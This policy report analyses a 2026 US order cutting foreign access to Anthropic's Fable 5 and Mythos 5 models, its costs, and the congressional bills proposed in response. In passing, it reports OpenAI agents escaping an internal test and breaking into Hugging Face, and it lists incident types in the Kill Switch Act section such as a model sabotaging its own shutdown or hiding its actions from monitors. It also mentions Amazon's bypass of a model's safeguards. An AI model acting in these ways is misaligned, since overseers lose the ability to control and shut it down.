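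Switching off a model that customers had used for a year would be far more disruptive. Businesses can't rule that out, so some will spend money on a second supplier or put off using the best model. Greenberg Traurig also advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish users' nationality. That work costs money even if no further order comes, but nobody seems to have added up what companies have spent on it.

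Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of its own loss. Before selling shares to the public, it warned investors that the government could impose similar restrictions again and that these could do "significant reputational harm", according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also mentioned possible "material revenue losses", but in connection with its dispute with the Pentagon.

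The most detailed estimate is a forecast by the company FutureSearch, made while the models were still offline. FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would sell shares by 21 May 2027 from about 88 per cent to 78 per cent. It also lowered its pessimistic estimate of the company's value 90 days after the sale from $750 billion to $627 billion, but its central estimate of that value did not fall. Claude Code, Anthropic's fastest-growing product, ran on models that the order did not restrict.

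When the Commerce Department lifted the controls, FutureSearch raised its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's valuation to about $720 billion. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than the central forecast made during the shutdown, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). The order evidently did no lasting damage to the company's plans to go public. It is still unknown how many sales the company lost in June.

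### Defenders

Security professionals complained loudest about the shutdown. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook now at the security firm Corridor, organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos told Axios that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". The signatories called the controls a unilateral disarmament of Western defenders. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that the signatories disagreed about whether the government should regulate AI at all, but agreed that any controls should follow from scientific evaluation and an open, democratic process.

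Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders must obey such rules and attackers don't. He assumed that adversaries already had frontier models or "prior ones that are almost as powerful". That was partly true in June. State hackers had used older Claude models, but the open-weight models that anyone could run were still months behind frontier models at hacking.

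Some of the signatories had warned about the dangers of Mythos in April, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Their positions are consistent, because a person can reasonably want to keep a tool from the public and still want hospitals' security teams to have it.

The letter's argument applies better to Mythos 5 than to Fable 5, whose classifiers blocked many searches for vulnerabilities anyway. More than 100 American organisations could use Mythos 5 again after two weeks, but others waited longer. When the controls ended, Anthropic said the government had cleared Mythos 5 for American organisations and that the company would work with officials to extend access to more partners at home and abroad (MLex, 2026).

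Nobody has published a count of the flaws that went unrepaired because of the order, but Anthropic's public dashboard allows a rough estimate for open-source software. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers repaired 532 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, or a little over three a day. At that rate, they would have made about 58 fewer repairs if all of this work had stopped for eighteen days. The true number was probably lower, since maintainers already had a backlog of about 1,500 reports. The estimate excludes companies that use the model to examine their own private software, which may have lost more because a company such as Microsoft has the staff to repair what the model finds.

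### Foreign researchers and small developers

Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and Fable 5 for eighteen days, and they needed both for their work. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would convince many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models following U.S. government export ban*.

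No one has published figures on departures that would test his prediction. A longer ban could plausibly have driven some people away, since an engineer who can't use her company's best model can't do much to improve it. Losing those people would also have longer-lasting effects than losing a model for a few weeks, because a researcher who moves to a Chinese laboratory takes her experience with her. An eighteen-day interruption seems a weak reason to move to another country, but people on work visas may worry less about that interruption than about another order.

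Small developers have a different problem, which is that they may have no other income while they wait. Suppose a start-up has $60 million in the bank, spends $5 million a month and has one model ready to sell. A month's delay uses up a twelfth of its money. A large company can live on sales of its older models. But most start-ups fall below the threshold for review, and the framework exempts open-weight models, so this burden would fall on the few small companies whose closed models come close to the frontier.

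A small firm may also want early access to other companies' models as a trusted partner. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that officials who help choose the partners can "pick winners and losers", and that those left out may be less prepared for new cyber threats. They still support a voluntary review because they think the security benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

### How allies responded

The June order treated allied governments and companies the same way as Russia and China, though the allies had done nothing to provoke it. Within days, the European Union began pushing for guaranteed access to American models, The Next Web reported. A guarantee would let European hospitals and banks plan, but Washington might not keep it during the next emergency.

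Some people in the industry were worried about the review process before the June order. In May, one source asked Axios whether a developer that gave the US government a model for up to 90 days before release could still share it with allies who wanted to run their own safety tests. The June order shortened the window but did not settle that question.

American limits give foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers, but many have no good alternative at home. Fortune wrote in June that "China has its own; Europe has no real answer." A German hospital that no longer trusted American suppliers could run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. No government could switch that model off, but it would usually be weaker and have fewer safeguards.

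China has been courting other countries. On 17 July, the day after Kimi K3's release, President Xi Jinping said in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation", not a solo performance by one country. He promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new international organisation, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). The institute wrote that the US and China had spent that week arguing about whose models other people should use.

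TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reports that many companies were already choosing Chinese models over more powerful American ones in July because the Chinese models were cheaper. This makes it hard to tell how many customers the June order drove away, and nobody has published figures comparing foreign customers' choices before and after it. The nearest precedent is from 2024, when OpenAI blocked Chinese developers and Chinese companies quickly offered them free usage. But those developers lost access permanently, while most foreign users of Fable got it back in less than three weeks.

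### The cost of acting too late

People who want stronger controls argue that a government can end a delay but can't reverse the harm from a release. Holding back a safe model means users get it a month later, while hackers with a dangerous one could steal data or shut down a hospital's computers, forcing it to turn patients away. Officials usually have to decide before they know whether a model is dangerous, which is a good reason to accept some unnecessary delays.

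The people harmed by a model may also have had no part in the decision to release it. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more damage than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. The warning shows that a developer could not expect to pay for a catastrophe. It doesn't show that one is likely, because companies list every conceivable danger in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits. Hospitals, banks and their customers would bear much of the loss.

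A month's delay in releasing a model is worthwhile only if defenders use the time to prevent harm. Otherwise, it just postpones the harm. Let *p* be the chance that releasing the model now leads to serious harm, *H* the size of that harm in dollars, and *s* the share that the delay would prevent. The delay is worthwhile if it costs less than *p* × *H* × *s*. For example, if there is a 1 per cent chance of $50 billion in damage and the delay would prevent a fifth of it, the delay is worth up to $100 million. If the possible damage is $1 trillion, it is worth up to $2 billion.

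Nobody knows the true figures, and much of the disagreement is about *p*. Sacks said in June that there was "very little evidence" of the imminent catastrophe some people feared, but he also said Mythos was at the level of a cyberweapon. By September he was saying "this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

The argument that harm is irreversible is strongest for open-weight models, which the White House's framework leaves out. Officials can accept somewhat more risk with a hosted model if somebody is watching for misuse, because its developer can switch it off. Delay can also do permanent harm, for instance when a criminal exploits a flaw that a defender would have found with the withheld model.

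Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among the administration officials who took the risks of frontier models seriously and wanted Trump to sign the May order, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 others in the MAGA movement wanted to go much further, and urged him days before the cancelled signing to make testing mandatory. Kessler, the head of BIS, expected more rules for frontier models. Anthropic had proposed in June that the government be able to block models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue.

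Frazier and Rozenshtein also argue for acting early because a government without a settled procedure will improvise one after a crisis, under political pressure, and will probably go too far. They wrote this on 26 May. Seventeen days later, after a day or so of telephone calls, the Commerce Department cut off every foreign national's access to two models. Trump had signed the order by then, but the review it called for did not yet exist. A working procedure might have let officials test Amazon's finding before they acted, which would have spared customers and defenders much of the disruption.

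The administration has since moved further towards persuasion. It circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory body for frontier developers, but the draft stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the safety accord six companies signed in September provides for internal and external reviews, and that Trump described it as a way for them to "self-police". In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. This approach delays developers little, but it relies on them to hold back a dangerous model when they would lose money by doing so.

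### What the public thinks

Axios reported that when Trump cancelled the May signing, he was trying to keep regulation light while responding to growing public hostility to AI, including within his own party. Kahn (2026) wrote that much of the MAGA movement favoured regulating AI. Sacks's preference for speed therefore meets resistance even among the president's supporters.

Hostility to AI is weaker evidence of support for access limits than of support for slowing development, because limiting who may use a finished model doesn't necessarily slow development of the next one. Someone who wants stricter testing before release may still not trust the government to decide who gets a model, or may want the local bank or hospital to have the best available tool against hackers.

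## What rules has Congress been asked to write?

Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would affect access to advanced AI models. The Remote Access Security Act, which has advanced furthest, would widen the Commerce Department's power over foreigners' use of American technology. Two newer bills would let officials shut down a dangerous model under stated conditions, with some court review. None appears to have become law by early December 2026, and none would clearly have prevented the June order against Anthropic.

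### Letters to the administration

CyberScoop (2026) reported that members of both parties reacted warily to the June order. On 18 June the Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin and the Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a letter with twelve questions and asked for answers by 26 June (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). They asked about the order's legal basis, who had tested the models, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. They also asked whether Anthropic had been given the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and who could restore access.

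The Commerce Department does not appear to have published a reply. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, came closest to giving one in July testimony reported by S&P Global, but he addressed only a small part of what the members had asked. Three of the letter's four signatories later sponsored bills that would set rules for shutting down a model.

Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to six senior officials on 3 August, the day the administration announced it had finished its unpublished review framework. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already seen a draft and suggested changes, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026).

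In their letter, published by the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), the senators asked nine questions and gave officials 30 days to answer. They asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a flaw the developer could repair, and from an ability too dangerous to allow. They also asked what legal basis officials have for informally requesting changes to a model, perhaps while mentioning export controls, and how officials record such requests. Those records could help greatly to settle whether the review amounts to licensing, because they would show whether a "voluntary" change had followed a threat. The administration does not appear to have answered this letter in public either.

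The senators also argued that unpredictable orders drive customers to Chinese models. They pointed out that the share price of one Chinese laboratory on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the June shutdown. This is weak evidence, because the rise shows at most what investors expected and may have been caused by other news. The senators mainly asked for a law with public standards, because they thought no executive framework could be predictable enough.

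### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026).

The bill's supporters are mainly concerned about chips. The advocacy group FDD Action argues in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that foreign adversaries can now use the cloud to access advanced chips they aren't allowed to buy. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* covers any item under US export jurisdiction if the Commerce Secretary determines that its use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The user can be in the United States,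 as long as the item is somewhere else. A Canadian engineer in Ohio who uses a model running in Virginia would fit the definition.

The bill sets no time limit on restrictions and creates no new right to challenge them in court. Commerce would have to tell two congressional committees about planned regulations and their likely effect on the economy, but would not need the committees' approval. The reporting requirement does not mention letters to individual companies.

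If the bill had been law in June, Lutnick could have sent Anthropic much the same letter with a stronger legal basis. He would still have had to show that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were items covered by the export rules, but would not have had to argue that sending a prompt was an export. The bill would have removed one of the best objections to the order without adding much protection for the people the order cut off. After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it was awaiting action when Latham & Watkins wrote about it.

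### The FRONTIER Act and the draft behind it

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began with a much broader proposal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft dated 2 June, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It would give CAISI a basis in law and require developers to disclose how they manage risks and to undergo outside audits. It also covers AI fraud, workers and help for maintainers of important open-source software. Its table of contents lists no power to suspend a model.

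On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which does contain such a power. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes it as part of the same effort. The sponsors also changed the definition of catastrophic risk. The June draft covered help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The July bill added help with making a cyber weapon, which is much closer to what officials had feared from Mythos.

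The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Restrictions could apply to everyone or only to certain people, uses or channels, so an order could exclude foreigners or block only security work.

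In an emergency, the process would work like this:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. He first gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explains in writing why the danger is too urgent.
2. Congress receives a copy within three days. The order has to state what would end it.
3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. He has to disclose the information he relied on and show that the evidence is adequate.
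4. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary has to issue a final order with a written finding. That lasts 90 days, and he can renew it only on a new finding.

The department that issued the order would also hold the hearing. A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, which is a much easier test for a developer to meet than the one courts apply to export controls. But except for some constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until there was a final one.

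The bill also requires the largest developers to hire licensed outside experts to assess their safety measures. Experts who find an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A licensed assessor's report would be a better basis for an order than a phone call from another technology company.

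One weakness of the bill is that its emergency power applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. De Mooy warns that such thresholds become less effective as training becomes more efficient. The bill counts the computing used in later stages of training, but if developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

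Staffing may also be a problem. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the duties that the bill gives to a new Under Secretary, such as licensing the outside experts, reviewing incident reports and advising on emergency orders. Many of the rules are due within 180 days. The Secretary has to consult the Under Secretary before making a finding but doesn't need the official's agreement, so if the office were understaffed, the Secretary could still issue orders, but with less expert advice.

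The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. According to Trahan's summary, the bill is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Those laws require disclosure and incident reports but do not restrict who may use a model.

### Shutdown orders and incident reports

Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act deals mainly with models that escape human control. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office argued that no law now guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems.

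The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a 2026 House bill, would require large developers to be able to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order these steps once it determined that a serious incident had occurred. Such incidents include a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or doing something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. Orders would have no expiry date. A developer would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and 60 days to go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

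The bill excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. That exclusion might cover a case like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the controlled environment, but the sponsors could settle the question by saying so in the bill.

Moran's other proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would give developers seven days to tell Commerce about events such as the theft of model weights, or about a model's ability to give serious help to hackers. They would also have to report near misses in which only luck prevented harm. If the risk was imminent or continuing, Commerce would have 48 hours to inform congressional leaders and committee chairs. The bill contains no explicit power to restrict access.

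Officials could not use these reports to regulate or punish the developer, but they could use them to prevent a risk to national security. A company that reported a jailbreak might therefore still receive an order like the one in June. That could make developers reluctant to report borderline cases, despite penalties of up to $2 million a day.

### The proposals compared

The first row of the table covers current practice. It describes the export-control power that Commerce used in June, because the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 gives officials no formal power to block a model.

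| Rules | Who could restrict a model | Required finding | Time limit | Review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice | Commerce | For the June letter, an unacceptable risk of foreign military-intelligence use | None | Very limited court review | In force |
| Remote Access Security Act | Commerce | Remote use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy | None | Nothing new | Passed the House in January; went to the Senate Banking Committee |
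| Great American AI Act | No such power listed | None | None | None | Discussion draft from June |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Hearing in the department; court review of final orders | Introduced in July; went to two House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | A serious incident has occurred outside testing | None | Petition to the department; federal appeals court | Introduced in the House in July |
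| AI Incident Reporting Act | Nobody | None | None | None | Went to a House committee in June |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after the House referred it to the committees. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### A temporary power with court review

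The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch temporarily restrict a model. Officials would have to disclose the restriction, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to overrule it. The think tank distrusts the current president but accepts that a president may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model.

The main objection is that a temporary order can do its damage before anybody reviews it. The June shutdown lasted eighteen days. A provisional order issued under the FRONTIER Act on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July, so the shutdown could have begun and ended without a judge considering whether the evidence justified it. Supporters can reply that officials already have a power with no time limit, so a limited one would be an improvement.

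That reply works only if the new power replaces the old one. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but it wouldn't limit restrictions made on other grounds. Lutnick's letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, so he could have sent it even if the bill had been law. Anthropic could have sued, arguing that fear of a catastrophic cyberattack was a substantial part of his real reason, but it might have lost. The Center for American Progress's proposal is better because it would apply the safeguards to every restriction on a model, whatever law officials use.

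If Lutnick had relied on the FRONTIER Act, he would have had to send the order to Congress by 15 June and say what Anthropic had to do to end it. At a hearing, he would have had to connect Amazon's finding to a disaster on the scale the bill describes. That would have been difficult, because the technique reportedly exposed a few simple flaws that were already known, and the bill excludes information available from sources other than AI models. The order might have stayed in force for weeks, but on the published evidence it should have failed at the hearing.

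### A power to block unsafe releases

Anthropic asked in June for a law letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier bill that would require developers to take part in a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request.

Critics say this amounts to licensing, and that it would delay useful models and favour companies that can afford the process, including Anthropic. De Mooy proposes a fixed deadline for reviews, which would address much of the complaint about delay. She also wants officials to choose from a short list of outcomes, such as approval, approval with conditions or a limited release. Neither proposal would remove the cost of the tests, which would still burden small developers more than large ones.

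A test before release would probably not have stopped Fable 5. Government testers had reportedly examined the model, and Amazon found the bypass only after it was on sale. Anthropic's proposal would therefore have needed a separate procedure for models already in use. In June, such a procedure could have required officials to repeat Amazon's work with other models, as Anthropic later did, before ordering a recall.

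### Voluntary testing, or prosecution alone

Congress could also leave testing voluntary. The Congressional Research Service points out that this leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part or a review is too short to find the danger. Defenders of voluntary testing can answer that the leading developers have mostly cooperated, and that officials can change their tests faster than Congress can change a law. Better testers would help under any of these plans. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI has proposed strengthening CAISI and turning the state laws into a federal law that would override them.

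But testing isn't really voluntary if officials can threaten a company with export controls when it refuses. A voluntary system would have required officials to show Anthropic the evidence in June, ask it to withdraw Fable 5, and accept a refusal. The model would then have stayed on sale for the roughly two weeks Anthropic needed to train a new safeguard. The risk of waiting was probably small, because Amazon's technique added so little to what attackers could already do. With a universal jailbreak, the risk might have been very large, and officials would have had no way to act.

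A narrower approach would set no limits on access and rely on prosecuting people who misuse a model. But prosecutors usually act too late to prevent the harm, and they can rarely reach foreign intelligence officers. Supporters can reply that access limits don't reliably stop those officers either, and that relying on prosecution leaves hospitals and banks free to use the best tools for defence.

In June this approach would have required nothing of Anthropic or its customers. No attack using Amazon's technique was publicly known, so there was nobody to prosecute. The fear that foreign spies might use the models would have remained, with Anthropic's own checks on its customers as the main protection.
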